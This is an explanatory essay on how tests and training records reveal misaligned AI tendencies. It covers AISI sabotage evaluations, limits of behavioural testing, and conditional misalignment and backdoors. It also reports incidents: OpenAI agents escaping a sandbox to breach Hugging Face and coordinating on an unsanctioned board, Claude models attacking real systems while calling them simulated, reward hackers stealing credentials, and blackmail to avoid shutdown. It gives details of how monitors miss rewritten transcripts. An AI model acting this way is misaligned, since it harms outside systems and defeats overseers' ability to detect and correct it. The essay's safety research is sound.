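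The scenarios varied the purpose of the research, the kind of work, whether the model under study was the assistant itself, and whether the assistant worked alone or with a user. The team ran them with Petri, the automated auditing tool, inside a copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They recorded the requests the real product sends and reproduced its tools and system prompt to make the copy realistic.

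The most useful part of the design is its comparison with real work. The team took logs of UK AISI staff using Claude Code, had a language model summarise each task, and ran those ordinary tasks through the simulation. They could then compare real tasks in the real environment, the same tasks in simulation, and sabotage scenarios in simulation. If a model can distinguish the first two, the simulation looks fake, but if it can distinguish only the sabotage scenarios, it is detecting a difference in the tasks rather than the environment.

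On simulated ordinary tasks, the three Claude models performed close to chance when asked which of two transcripts came from a test. The best of them, the Opus 4.5 snapshot, was right 62% of the time. All three could still tell the sabotage scenarios from real use, and they often mentioned the sensitive, high-stakes subject when explaining their answers. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment*, a summary that covers only the Claude models, describes the safety scenarios as "somewhat recognisable". Souly and colleagues argue that this may be partly unavoidable because companies don't yet give models many jobs of this kind. If they did, a model might be equally suspicious of the real jobs, and the tests would still be representative.

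The Opus 4.5 snapshot mentioned unprompted that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases without a chain of thought and 17.1% with one. The figures for Sonnet 4.5 were 26.5% and 36.3%. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but its result isn't comparable with the others because the team had no access to its reasoning and it writes little other text while using tools.

Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by any of the four models. A grader flagged a small share of the runs. People read some of the flagged runs, and every one they read was a false alarm. Usually the model had given a reasonable justification for doing less than the ideal work.

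We can't apply the 3/n rule to this zero because several of the necessary numbers are missing. The case study doesn't give the total number of runs. Petri also rewinds a conversation and tries another approach when the model refuses or becomes suspicious, so several branches can come from one scenario and are not independent. The Opus 4.5 snapshot and Sonnet 4.5 often refused the work openly, which left fewer chances to sabotage it secretly. The team also had difficulty tuning the grader without a confirmed case of sabotage, so nobody knows what fraction of real cases it would catch.

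The result therefore shows that a serious attempt to provoke sabotage in these scenarios produced no confirmed cases. It doesn't establish how often the model would sabotage research. It is some evidence against the Opus 4.5 snapshot having a strong or easily provoked tendency to do so, and Souly and colleagues call it "initial evidence". They also warn that a model might sabotage research only when it is highly confident of escaping detection, or only after a trigger they did not try. Applying the result to the released Opus 4.5 also requires assuming that training after the snapshot didn't change the relevant behaviour.

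The refusals, by contrast, also appeared outside the tests. Sonnet 4.5 refused to help one of the researchers format the study's scenario descriptions because the research involved deception. Two anecdotes can't establish a rate, but they suggest that the simulation brought out at least one real tendency.

### A theorem about what tests cannot identify

One might hope that enough testing would eventually settle the matter. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves that under certain assumptions it can't. In the proof, an alignment hypothesis θ is a complete account of how a model would act in every possible situation. It gives the probability of each action a as π(a | h, z), where h is the interaction so far and z is anything the model can observe that is correlated with being in a test. The theorem makes three assumptions:

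- The testers observe the model in only a finite set of situations.
- The hypotheses under consideration include some on which the model's behaviour depends on z.
- At least two hypotheses, θ and θ′, agree in every situation that the testers observe and disagree somewhere else.

The probability of any test transcript is the product of the probabilities of the testers' moves and the model's moves, averaged over the possible values of z. The testers' moves follow the same rules under both hypotheses, and the model's moves have the same probabilities because θ and θ′ agree throughout the test. So each transcript has the same probability under both hypotheses, and no analysis of the transcripts can favour one over the other, however many times the same tests are repeated.

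Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with an agent that must cross a grid without stepping in lava. In all 1,000 test layouts, blue guardrails line the bridge, but in real use they are there only half the time. One agent avoids lava everywhere. A second relies on the guardrails and falls in without them. A third takes the safe route when it sees plenty of guardrails and otherwise risks a shortcut through the lava to save steps. All three are designed to behave safely when the guardrails are there, so the tests can't distinguish the agent that avoids lava everywhere from the one that is merely fragile or the one that is pursuing another aim.

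The first assumption always holds, since nobody can test every input. The second is plausible for current models. GPT-5.2 could identify nearly every conventional test, although a model that can detect a test won't necessarily act on it. Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small Llama model to comply when the prompt explicitly signalled an evaluation and to behave differently when it did not. This shows that ordinary fine-tuning can produce such a model, but not that developers do so by accident.

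The theorem rests mostly on its third assumption. If two hypotheses agree on everything in the test, it follows almost immediately that the test can't separate them, whether or not the model recognises tests. Such pairs are easy to construct on paper. By the same reasoning, no finite set of trials can prove that a bridge won't collapse on a day when it wasn't tested, yet engineers reasonably trust bridges because they know how steel behaves. The theorem assigns no probability to θ′, so a regulator can't use it to judge how worried to be about a model that has passed. That depends on how likely training is to produce a model that behaves well only in tests. Santos-Grueiro presents the theorem as a limit on what passing can prove, and accepts that tests can find real faults and reduce risk.

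A second result shows what it would take to close the gap. Let R record whether the model is in a test or in real use, with equal chances of each, and let I(Z; R) be the amount of information that the model's observations carry about R. If V is the largest difference between the probabilities of any behaviour in tests and in use, then

V ≤ √(2 × I(Z; R)).

If the observations carry no information about R, the model must behave the same in tests and in real jobs. But the bound weakens quickly as that information, I(Z; R), increases from zero towards its maximum of about 0.69 in natural units. At only 0.005, the bound already permits a difference of 10 percentage points, roughly the gap between misbehaving in 45% of tests and in 55% of real jobs. For a model that never misbehaves in tests to misbehave in 10% of real jobs, I(Z; R) must be higher, at about 0.036 or more by the stricter inequality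 from which Santos-Grueiro derives this bound, but that is still only a twentieth of the maximum. To guarantee a difference of less than 1 point, I(Z; R) would have to be below 0.00005. UK AISI's work on realism reduces I(Z; R) for ordinary tasks, but its sabotage scenarios remain recognisable enough that the bound guarantees little about behaviour in them.

### Misbehaviour that needs a cue

Experiments can show whether training produces models that pass the usual tests and fail others. In an early demonstration, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained models to misbehave when a certain cue appeared in the prompt. The hidden behaviour persisted through standard safety training. The obvious objection was that no honest developer would train a model that way.

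*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) partly answers this objection, because its models learned to misbehave in ways that nobody had put in the training data. The paper builds on earlier work on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code without telling the user, starts to behave badly in general. It may praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice. Developers have proposed remedies such as diluting the bad examples with good ones or training further on good ones afterwards. Dubiński and colleagues confirmed that these remedies make the models look normal on the usual questions, then changed the questions to resemble the bad training data.

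Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The rest were normal and contained no fish. When asked eight general questions 100 times each, the model never gave a misaligned answer. By the 3/n rule, 800 clean answers would suggest a rate below about 0.4%. But when the researchers changed one remark about being bored on a road trip to say "fishing trip" instead, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. The 800 answers could not reveal this because they came from only eight questions, none of which mentioned the sea.

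The pattern also appeared with other data and other remedies.

| Training | Cue in the test | Misaligned answers without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: 20% insecure code, 80% good chat | Instruction to format the answer as code | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1: the same mixture | The same | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o: insecure code, then 10,000 good chat examples | The same | Near zero | 0.41% |
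| GPT-4.1: insecure code that users requested for teaching | Request framed as teaching material | Near zero | 7.1% |

The cues alone did not cause the misbehaviour. GPT-4o without the fine-tuning gave no misaligned answers even with the code-formatting instruction, and models trained on secure code stayed near zero when the questions mentioned teaching. But the strength of the effect varied a lot. Training on 10,000 good examples after the insecure code removed most of the problem, leaving a rate of 0.41%. With the teaching cue, GPT-4o trained on the teaching data reached 0.3%, compared with 7.1% for GPT-4.1.

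Dubiński and colleagues also studied inoculation prompting, in which the developer adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour look requested, so that the model doesn't learn it as its normal conduct. This usually suppressed the behaviour when the test had no system prompt. But the behaviour often returned when the researchers put the training instruction back, and in one experiment it also returned with instructions that resembled the original, including one with the opposite meaning. One tester could therefore see nothing while another accidentally triggers the behaviour by adding a line telling the model to behave well.

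Inoculation worked better when the model trained on its own answers, which is closer to how companies do reinforcement learning. With the exact training instruction, GPT-4.1 gave 11.6% misaligned answers after training on its own answers and 21.6% after training on another model's. The version trained on its own answers gave no misaligned answers with the similar or opposite instructions. This narrower trigger is safer for users but harder for a tester to find.

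These experiments make the theorem's third assumption more realistic, although they are small and artificial and don't show that any released model has such a condition built in. A developer could create two models that are nearly indistinguishable on the usual questions just by letting some bad examples into one model's training data and diluting them with good ones. Large training sets probably contain some bad examples, and developers always mix them with good ones.

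The cues usually resembled the bad training data or the instructions that came with it, so a tester who knows what the model trained on can write prompts that imitate the most suspicious parts. For the coding agent, these might be past training tasks in which changing a test earned a high score. An outsider who can't see the training data has to guess at the cues, and may run thousands of clean tests without ever including one.

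## Tracing the behaviour back through training

A tendency in the released weights must have entered them during training, and usually only the developer has the records and computing power to find out when. The timing matters both for fixing the tendency and for assigning blame. A developer that rewarded cheating for a month while holding the transcripts is more to blame than one whose model picked up the habit from pretraining text and rarely showed it before release.

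### Running one test on many checkpoints

The most direct method is to run the same test on a series of checkpoints and look for the point where the rate of the behaviour changes. Only the weights should differ between runs, so the jobs, scaffold, system prompt, sampling settings and grader all have to stay fixed. Otherwise a jump in the rate might only be due to a stricter grader.

In an invented example, the company behind the coding agent has kept six sets of weights from its RL run, and a tester tries each set once on each of the same 400 bugs.

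| Weights (invented figures) | Rewritten tests in 400 jobs | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 2 | 0.5% | 0.1–1.8% |
| 20% of the way through RL | 3 | 0.8% | 0.3–2.2% |
| 40% | 2 | 0.5% | 0.1–1.8% |
| 60% | 11 | 2.8% | 1.5–4.9% |
| 80% | 24 | 6.0% | 4.1–8.8% |
| Released weights | 28 | 7.0% | 4.9–9.9% |

The interval for the 60% checkpoint overlaps those in the rows above it, so comparing neighbouring rows leaves some doubt about whether anything changed. But the first three checkpoints have similar rates, and together they give 7 rewritten tests in 1,200 jobs, a rate of 0.6% with an interval of 0.3% to 1.2%. The interval for the 60% checkpoint is entirely above that range. If all four checkpoints had the same true rate, at least 11 of their 18 rewritten tests would fall in the 60% group only about once in 800 tries. This figure slightly overstates the evidence, because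 the tester picked that row after seeing that it was high. Running the 40% and 60% checkpoints again on new bugs would check the result, and testing any checkpoints saved between them would narrow down when the change happened.

In this example, the model occasionally rewrote tests even before RL began, so the date the tendency first appeared is earlier than the date it became common. Even for the released weights, the evidence falls just short of showing that the agent cheats at least 5% of the time, because the interval for the cheating rate starts at 4.9%.

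Very early and very late checkpoints are the hardest to interpret. A model fresh from pretraining has not learned to follow instructions and may never open a test file, so a cheating rate of zero is weak evidence about its inclinations. The tester should also count how many jobs got far enough for cheating to be possible. If the rate falls in late checkpoints, the model may have become better at recognising tests rather than less inclined to cheat.

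### Present by a stage, or caused by it

A checkpoint series shows when the tendency was already present, but not what caused it. Suppose the company added a new batch of training tasks halfway through RL, and the agent could earn full marks on some of them by editing the test. The new batch is the most obvious explanation, but the agent may also have become good enough around then to find the test files in a large project, which would have given an existing tendency its first real opportunity. Or the company may have started to allow more attempts per job. All three explanations fit the table equally well.

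A stage of training can also cause a tendency that a fixed test doesn't detect. In the experiments on conditional misalignment, the fine-tuned models looked normal until the prompt resembled the bad training data, so a test without that cue would show no change across the fine-tuning stage.

Evidence that the disposition was present by some stage of training and still there at the end is enough to show that the released weights had it. Showing that a stage caused it requires evidence about what the model would have become without that stage. The disposition may also have more than one cause. If the agent cheats only because it was trained both on tasks with loopholes and to be very persistent, removing either part of the training would stop the cheating, so each can reasonably be called a cause.

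### Searching the training transcripts

During RL, the developer can store each attempt at a task, known as an episode, with the model's reasoning, actions and score. These transcripts are dated evidence of how the model behaved during training. They also include the score the behaviour received, which no test of the finished model can supply. If the agent rewrote a test and got full marks, that episode pushed the weights towards rewriting tests again.

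Developers use other models to search training episodes because there are millions, too many for people to read, and the search is only as good as those models. Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview gives some indication of how well this works. Before training, the company checked its training tasks for flaws that would encourage reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task as intended. It found and fixed many flaws but missed others, and it has not measured how often the check succeeds. During RL, automated monitors read the episodes.

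Anthropic tested these monitors on known bad data. They reliably detected every dataset that earlier research had shown to cause emergent misalignment. They also flagged about 90% of the sample reward hacks often enough that Anthropic would have rated them a severe problem if they had appeared in training. Most of the misses looked like ordinary sloppiness or overconfidence. In one, the model tried to misuse a tool, and the monitor classified this as wasted effort. In others, the model did only the part of the task that would be graded, or stated a wrong answer so confidently that a grader accepted it. The monitors missed one hack because an inoculation prompt had described it as allowed.

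The 90% is a share of the hacks that Anthropic thought to try. The monitors may catch a different share of all bad episodes, and the figure doesn't measure how well they detect behaviours missing from the sample. Anthropic also had Mythos Preview rewrite the transcripts to look more innocent. A single rewrite never brought a hack below the threshold for a severe problem, but about 40% of the hacks fell below it when Mythos Preview had up to 50 attempts and could learn from the monitor's reasoning. Anthropic considers this test unrealistically hard on the monitors because it does not train its models to get past them. Avoiding such training also makes a lack of alerts more informative, since a model trained against its monitor might learn what the monitor misses.

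Much of the search relies on the chain of thought, which is a poor guide if training has taught the model to make its reasoning look good. Anthropic found that a technical error had let the scoring software see the chain of thought in about 8% of Mythos Preview's RL episodes. These episodes mostly involved office work and operating a computer through its screen, with a few scientific tasks. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic does not know how much it changed these models' reasoning.

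Even when a monitor finds the right episodes, people may not recognise their significance. During training, monitors caught Mythos Preview escalating its own access when something blocked it. Anthropic then deployed the model internally, and later admitted it had not been aware of the level of risk. Its staff had seen loosely similar reward hacking in training and felt some concern, but could not tell how it would carry over to real use. The company now thinks the bad behaviour in use came mainly from accidental generalisation, with some direct reinforcement. If so, a search of the training transcripts for the same behaviour could find almost nothing, even though training caused it.

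### Early signs in the Hugging Face case

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking an internal cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for solutions to their tasks. OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August, traces related behaviour back to May, including some that occurred during training.

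On 8 May an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, because it depended on files the agent could not reach. The agent kept looking for a way to complete the task, and tried and failed to force its way onto the internet. On 12 May an agent in another training run left a note on a shared server, asking other agents for a missing file. The next day other agents began to find such notes and write their own, and the notes grew into a message board. Around 26 May an internal OpenAI team observed an agent using the board, as well as some forbidden internet access.

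On 27 June a security alert led OpenAI's responders to the board again, this time in the cybersecurity evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that the on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. In early July the agents' activity knocked out the server. OpenAI took it offline, fixed some of the weaknesses and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. OpenAI says its incident response leaders did not yet understand how significant the messages between agents were.

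These events prove that some models were improvising ways to communicate, and seeking access they were not supposed to have, two months before the attack. They do not prove that the weights used in the attack produced that earlier behaviour, because OpenAI's account of the May events does not identify the models in those training runs, and any model still in training had different weights by July.

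OpenAI's later search of its training records comes closer. An internal research model that the company never intended to release did most of the damage. In one training run that contributed to this model, agents probed their surroundings for forbidden routes more often as training went on. The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed roughly level, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data, rose sharply. OpenAI also found that some of the cheating had been rewarded. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it exactly and received a positive reward.

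The behaviour earned reward and then became more common, as we would expect if training was teaching it. But these rates come from whatever tasks the model was doing at the time, not from a fixed test. OpenAI notes that probing was especially common when tools or internet access failed, so a run of broken tasks could also have raised the rate. Testing a series of checkpoints on the same tasks would separate the two explanations. OpenAI also believes that the unofficial messages grew out of training with an official tool for collaboration between agents. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from transcripts, and OpenAI reports no retraining without the tool. The main model also trained while the board existed, so it may have learned to use such boards partly from finding one.

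After the attack, OpenAI searched millions of past episodes with methods it had improved because it now knew what to look for. Any pattern this search found was already in the records, but staff might not have found it in May. What the internal team saw in late May and what the responders saw in June are therefore better evidence of what people at OpenAI knew at the time.

Outside investigators have mainly examined the last part of this history. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities and tendencies, published a report in August, and beSpacific reposted it as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices, mostly studying activity between 7 and 13 July. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, writes in a summary with the same title that OpenAI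 had defined this period as the scope of the incident. The team could study the agents' transcripts, including their reasoning, and found that about 1,200 agents in separate environments had used an unsanctioned message board.

Readers who discussed *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the forum LessWrong highlighted passages about its limits. The investigators could not query the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. They had so little time that they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 models to read the transcripts, though GPT-5.6 Sol had played a minor part in the attack. In one case, the model reading the transcripts did not make explicit that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. One reader complained that the agreed list of questions excluded how and why the activity had arisen.

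The investigators did not have the main model, so they could not run a checkpoint series on it, and the public evidence about its training comes only from OpenAI. OpenAI says it moved the affected checkpoints to restricted storage, so someone could still run the series. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to investigate how the motives behind their most serious incidents arose from training, ideally with independent researchers doing or at least reviewing the work.

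### Retraining with one ingredient changed

To find out whether the suspicious batch of tasks caused the coding agent's cheating, the company can train two copies from the 40% checkpoint. One copy gets the same tasks as before, and the other gets those tasks with the loophole closed, so that editing a test no longer earns marks. Closing the loophole is better than deleting the tasks, because deleting them would also reduce coding practice. If the first copy ends up near 7% again and the second stays near 0.6%, the loophole caused most of the rise, at least in this recipe.

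Chance also affects the comparison, because two training runs with identical ingredients can produce models that behave somewhat differently. The only way to reduce this variation is to repeat the training, since testing each model on more bugs has no effect on it. Few companies would pay to train a large model several times. Starting from a checkpoint partway through training saves money, but it can only test ingredients added after that checkpoint.

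Researchers can also add a suspect ingredient to training that lacked it. If the behaviour then appears, the ingredient can produce it, but it may not have done so in a particular released model. Repeating that model's training without the ingredient tests this more directly.

Most of the published additions concern reward hacking. In 2025 Anthropic researchers trained a model in coding environments where it could cheat. It learned to cheat and, more surprisingly, also pretended to be aligned, cooperated with malicious users, and tried to sabotage code, including the research project's own. Ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. Preventing the cheating, using more varied safety training, and inoculation prompting all helped. But Anthropic later reported that small changes to its normal training had not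 readily produced coherent or subtle misalignment, though it was less confident that this would hold for a model as capable as Mythos Preview.

Later work suggests that the first step, learning to cheat, is easy to reproduce. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a 2026 conference paper, trained models on four games with built-in loopholes, and the models often learned to exploit them without being told to. OpenAI reports in its research on reward-seeking that training checkpoints of several frontier models reason explicitly about what their grader will reward.

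Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) ran the largest experiment of this kind in *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*. They took a checkpoint of a Claude Opus-sized model and trained it with large-scale RL in 80 of Anthropic's production environments they knew to be hackable. They see the result as a plausible stand-in for what normal training might produce if a developer made no serious effort to prevent cheating. In simulated cyber evaluations, the trained model broke out of its isolated environment, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. The starting checkpoint never made an unauthorised attack. The trained model seemed well behaved when a test had no obvious grader, and the researchers say that ordinary alignment evaluations would hardly reveal the problem.

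Anthropic then ran this model, which it describes as a variant of Claude Opus 4.8, in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. The variant carried out the attack in 38% of runs, with an interval of about 26% to 52%. Eight production models, including the ordinary Opus 4.8, never did. An interval that wide corresponds to about 50 runs. If each production model had about as many runs, the upper bound on its rate would be about 6% by the rule of three.

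The difference is far too large to be luck, but the eight production models are an imperfect control because they differ from the variant in many other ways. The starting checkpoint is a better control because it shares the variant's whole history up to the hackable environments. But the variant also had much more RL than the checkpoint, which might make any model more persistent, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of cheating. Comparing the variant with a third copy, trained for just as long on the same tasks with the loopholes closed, would isolate it.

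The experiment also cannot explain OpenAI's incident on its own, because it used another company's model and a simplified scenario. Qi and colleagues conclude only that reward hacking in training is a "plausible risk factor" behind the recent incidents, which seems about right. The case that it contributed to OpenAI's incident is somewhat stronger when their result is combined with OpenAI's records, which show that cheating earned rewards and became more common over training.

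### The search for the origin of biased reasoning

During a cybersecurity evaluation, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems on the internet while repeatedly writing in its chain of thought that they were simulated, despite considerable evidence to the contrary. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. Anthropic searched for the cause using checkpoints, transcripts and retraining, and published the results in September 2026.

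The checkpoints were tested on 12 simulated scenarios that drew out biased reasoning. Each scenario was run five times per model, and a grader scored the reasoning from 1 (best) to 10. Claude Opus 5 averaged about 4.4 early in RL, 1.9 midway and 1.7 near the end. Claude Mythos 5.1 stayed below 2 throughout. A Mythos 5 checkpoint from midway through RL averaged about 5.2, and the finished model about 4.1. Mythos 5 therefore had the tendency by the middle of RL, and the rest of its training reduced it only slightly on this test.

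This test doesn't seem to fully capture what went wrong with Mythos 5. Several older models, from Claude Sonnet 4 to Opus 4.8, scored worse than Mythos 5, averaging about 4.5 to 5.9. Yet in simulations of the incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions far more often than any other model Anthropic tested, including three of these older ones (Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8). The newest models may also have had an advantage on the test, because Anthropic chose scenarios that had drawn out biased reasoning in Mythos 5 and other models.

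A classifier searched the transcripts for episodes in which a model recognised a rule or constraint, argued its way around it and then broke it.

| Share of episodes flagged | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 4.1% | 3.4% | 2.9% | 2.7% | 2.5% |
| Midway | 3.0% | 1.7% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| Late | 2.1% | 2.0% | 2.6% | 2.7% | 2.5% |

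Nearly all of this was mild. In 42% of the flagged Mythos 5 episodes, the model reasoned that the tests wouldn't check for what it was doing, and in only 0.5% it excused its behaviour by reasoning that the situation wasn't real. A separate search for reckless or dishonest acts excused this way found them in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's RL episodes, concentrated in computer tasks where a flaw made the intended solution unavailable. In one episode, the model paid for a ticket with a colleague's credit card and reasoned that this was fine in a sandbox. In the task families where this excuse appeared, its rate fell from 0.65% early in RL to 0.14% late in RL.

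If RL had steadily rewarded biased reasoning, the rate should have climbed, as probing did in OpenAI's training run. It stayed level or fell, and Anthropic concludes that its environments do not directly encourage the behaviour. That conclusion is reasonable for the average across tasks, but a few flawed tasks could still have rewarded biased reasoning while the rest discouraged it, and the mix of tasks changed between models. Anthropic also says it is unclear how closely the mild version in training is related to the severe one in the incident, so the transcripts may show a different tendency. And because the rate was already 3.4% early in Mythos 5's RL, some of the biased reasoning may have come from pretraining or fine-tuning.

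To explain the excuse, Anthropic hypothesises that a model trained mostly in simulations may come to assume it is in one whenever it is unsure. Models in training were right when they called their surroundings simulated, because the websites and applications were mock-ups. The hypothesis would explain the error in the incident even if training never rewarded bad reasoning, but it would not explain why the model inferred that harmful acts are acceptable in a simulation.

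The retraining result is the clearest of the three. Anthropic trained a second version of Mythos 5 from its mid-RL checkpoint, using more alignment environments. These included tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason, where the model earned reward only by accepting failure and leaving the obstacle alone. The second version's average score for biased reasoning was about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the finished Mythos 5 and 5.2 for the checkpoint.

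The extra environments lowered the score, but that does not show what had raised it, just as aspirin can relieve a headache that was not caused by a lack of aspirin. Anthropic says that it found no single root cause.

The search found that, before release, Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with a few early alignment environments and one without them. The second version also had new penalties for asking unnecessary questions. It scored slightly worse on the alignment evaluations of the time, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen between training runs. Employees found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now calls removing the environments a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment. Because the penalties also differed, comparing the two versions can't show how much the missing environments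 mattered. The comparison does show that Anthropic had a small warning before release, and that the variation between runs gave it a reason to discount that warning.

### Did the blackmail come from pretraining?

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several developers, acting as agents in fictional scenarios, would sometimes blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The company's risk report on Mythos Preview attributes this behaviour in Claude models to pretraining. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) sets out the evidence and considers three explanations: that Anthropic's training in good conduct had accidentally rewarded the behaviour, that the behaviour had spread from training meant to improve other skills, or that safety training had not covered some situations, and in those the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

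Anthropic's researchers favour a gap in training as the explanation for the misaligned behaviour. Nearly all of the Claude 4 models' training in good conduct consisted of chats without tools. This had worked for chatbots, but it gave the models little practice in behaving well as agents. When the researchers later added tool definitions to these chats, the rate of misaligned acts fell substantially, even though the tools served no purpose in the chats.

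The evidence for when the behaviour appeared is fairly good. Claude 4 was the first family of models that Anthropic assessed for alignment during training, and that assessment found the behaviour. The models that Kutasov and colleagues used had also finished pretraining before Anthropic published the blackmail scenarios, so they could not have learned the behaviour from published accounts of the test. *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic's shorter version of the same work, adds something close to a checkpoint series. Anthropic ran a scaled-down version of its later training on a smaller model and tracked the rate of misaligned acts, which fell slightly and then levelled off early.

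If the training in good conduct had caused the tendency, the rate should have risen. The result is weaker evidence against the second explanation, because the scaled-down training focused on alignment data and so could hardly test the effect of training in other skills. Kutasov and colleagues also report that alignment kept improving during RL in their experiments, even in a baseline run without their remedies. That makes RL an unlikely source of the tendency, provided that the RL in these experiments resembled the RL used to train the Claude 4 models.

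Another test changed only the AI's name in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI had a name other than Claude. The researchers infer that safety training had attached good behaviour to a character called Claude, and that under other names the model drew more on pretraining. The result fits this explanation, although the model still behaved badly quite often under the name Claude. The test does not show what in the pretraining text was responsible.

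Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the model "most likely" learned how AIs behave from science fiction, in which AIs are often hostile. To test the influence of such expectations, they took a base model (one that has had only pretraining) and trained it on 14 million tokens of new stories about AIs that behave well. None of the stories concerned blackmail or resembled the test scenarios. After generic chat training, this model misbehaved significantly less than one that had not been trained on the stories. Training on a larger set of documents, which also included texts about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

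This is good evidence that text of the kind used in pretraining can change how a model acts as an agent. Similarly, preliminary work by Hu, Wright and colleagues, *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, found that documents that discuss Claude's tendency to reward hack, without demonstrating it, can increase or decrease a model's reward hacking. So stories about treacherous AIs could plausibly have taught Claude to blackmail people.

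But adding good stories is also a remedy, and its success does not prove that bad stories caused the trouble. The same researchers found another remedy that involved no fiction about AIs. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on 3 million tokens of chats in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives thoughtful advice. The average rate of misaligned acts across three scenarios (blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime) fell from 22% to about 1%. This does not show that a lack of such advice in the training data had caused the blackmail. Pretraining text also contains thrillers, court reports and office gossip in which people blackmail one another for much the same reasons as the agent in the scenario.

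To test directly whether stories about hostile AIs contribute to blackmail, a developer could pretrain one model on the usual text and another on the same text without those stories, give both the same later training, and compare how often they resort to blackmail. Pretraining a frontier model twice would be extremely expensive. A pair of smaller models would cost much less, but they would have to be capable enough to see the opportunity for blackmail.

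## Reconstructing an incident by replaying it

Anthropic regularly tests its models' hacking skills before release. In the summer of 2026, it discovered that four models had attacked real outside systems during these tests without anyone noticing. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises (CTFs), in which a model has to break into a mock computer system and find a hidden piece of data. Each prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

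Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 stored transcripts, and disclosed them on 30 July. The search missed some transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Staff came across these in August while collecting material for METR, and among them found a fourth incident, which dated from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, including RL episodes and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. This search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

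Finding four known cases again is only modest evidence that the search was thorough, because a search that caught half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. A model that reads transcripts can also be misled by claims in them. When Anthropic tried one of its standard monitors on the transcript of Claude Mythos 5, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because Claude had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated. With Claude's reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%.

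The transcripts date the behaviour less precisely than one might hope. The September assessment gives a date only for the January incident, which involved an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6. Those weights existed before the finished model did, so the behaviour appeared during training, although later training may have changed it. For Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, the assessment says only that Anthropic regularly runs such evaluations before release. A company can run the same evaluation after release too, so this doesn't date the attacks. Mythos 5 entered use in June 2026, according to Järviniemi and colleagues. The fourth model was an internal research model, so it has no release date to compare. (Its reasoning mentions June 2026 as the apparent date.)

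The missing dates matter for deciding what Anthropic could have known. If the Mythos 5 attack came before June, Anthropic had the evidence in its files on release day. The dates matter less for deciding whether the released weights had the tendency, because Anthropic still has those weights and can run them again.

### Restarting the model at the decision point

Suppose the coding agent rewrites a test at step 212 of a long job. Running the whole job again may never recreate that situation, since every random choice affects later steps. An investigator can instead restart the agent at step 211, with the whole transcript up to that point, and count how often it rewrites the test in 100 attempts. The investigator can then add one message, saying that a hospital relies on that test, and count again. The weights and the rest of the transcript are the same in both sets of runs, so any difference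 beyond chance comes from the message.

Anthropic used this method on the Mythos 5 transcript, which runs to about 1,880 actions.

1. The researchers looked for the points where the model's course was still open. At action 58 it was exploring the systems it could reach and had not yet done anything harmful. At action 67 it was about to commit to its plan of attack.
2. They restarted the model at each point with the transcript so far.
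3. They edited the latest output, or added a new one, to make the target look more clearly real or more clearly simulated. One such cue was a genuine or fake security certificate.
4. They let the model continue for five turns. Another Claude model invented the tools' responses, so nothing reached the internet.
5. A grader model recorded whether Mythos 5 still took the action in question.

The cues strongly affected whether Mythos 5 wrote that the target might be real, but had no significant effect on whether it acted outside the exercise. At action 67, evidence that the target was real raised the share of replays in which the model wrote that it might be real from about 11% to 88%. Whichever cues it saw, the model acted outside the exercise in about 45% of replays from action 67 and between about 74% and 89% of replays from action 58. In one replay, it wrote that the target looked real or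 else was a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

A plain statement worked better than cues. When the researchers added a line saying the machine was a live host on the public internet and not a replica, Mythos 5 never continued along its original route. But in 22% of these replays, it looked for a simulated way to carry out the same plan.

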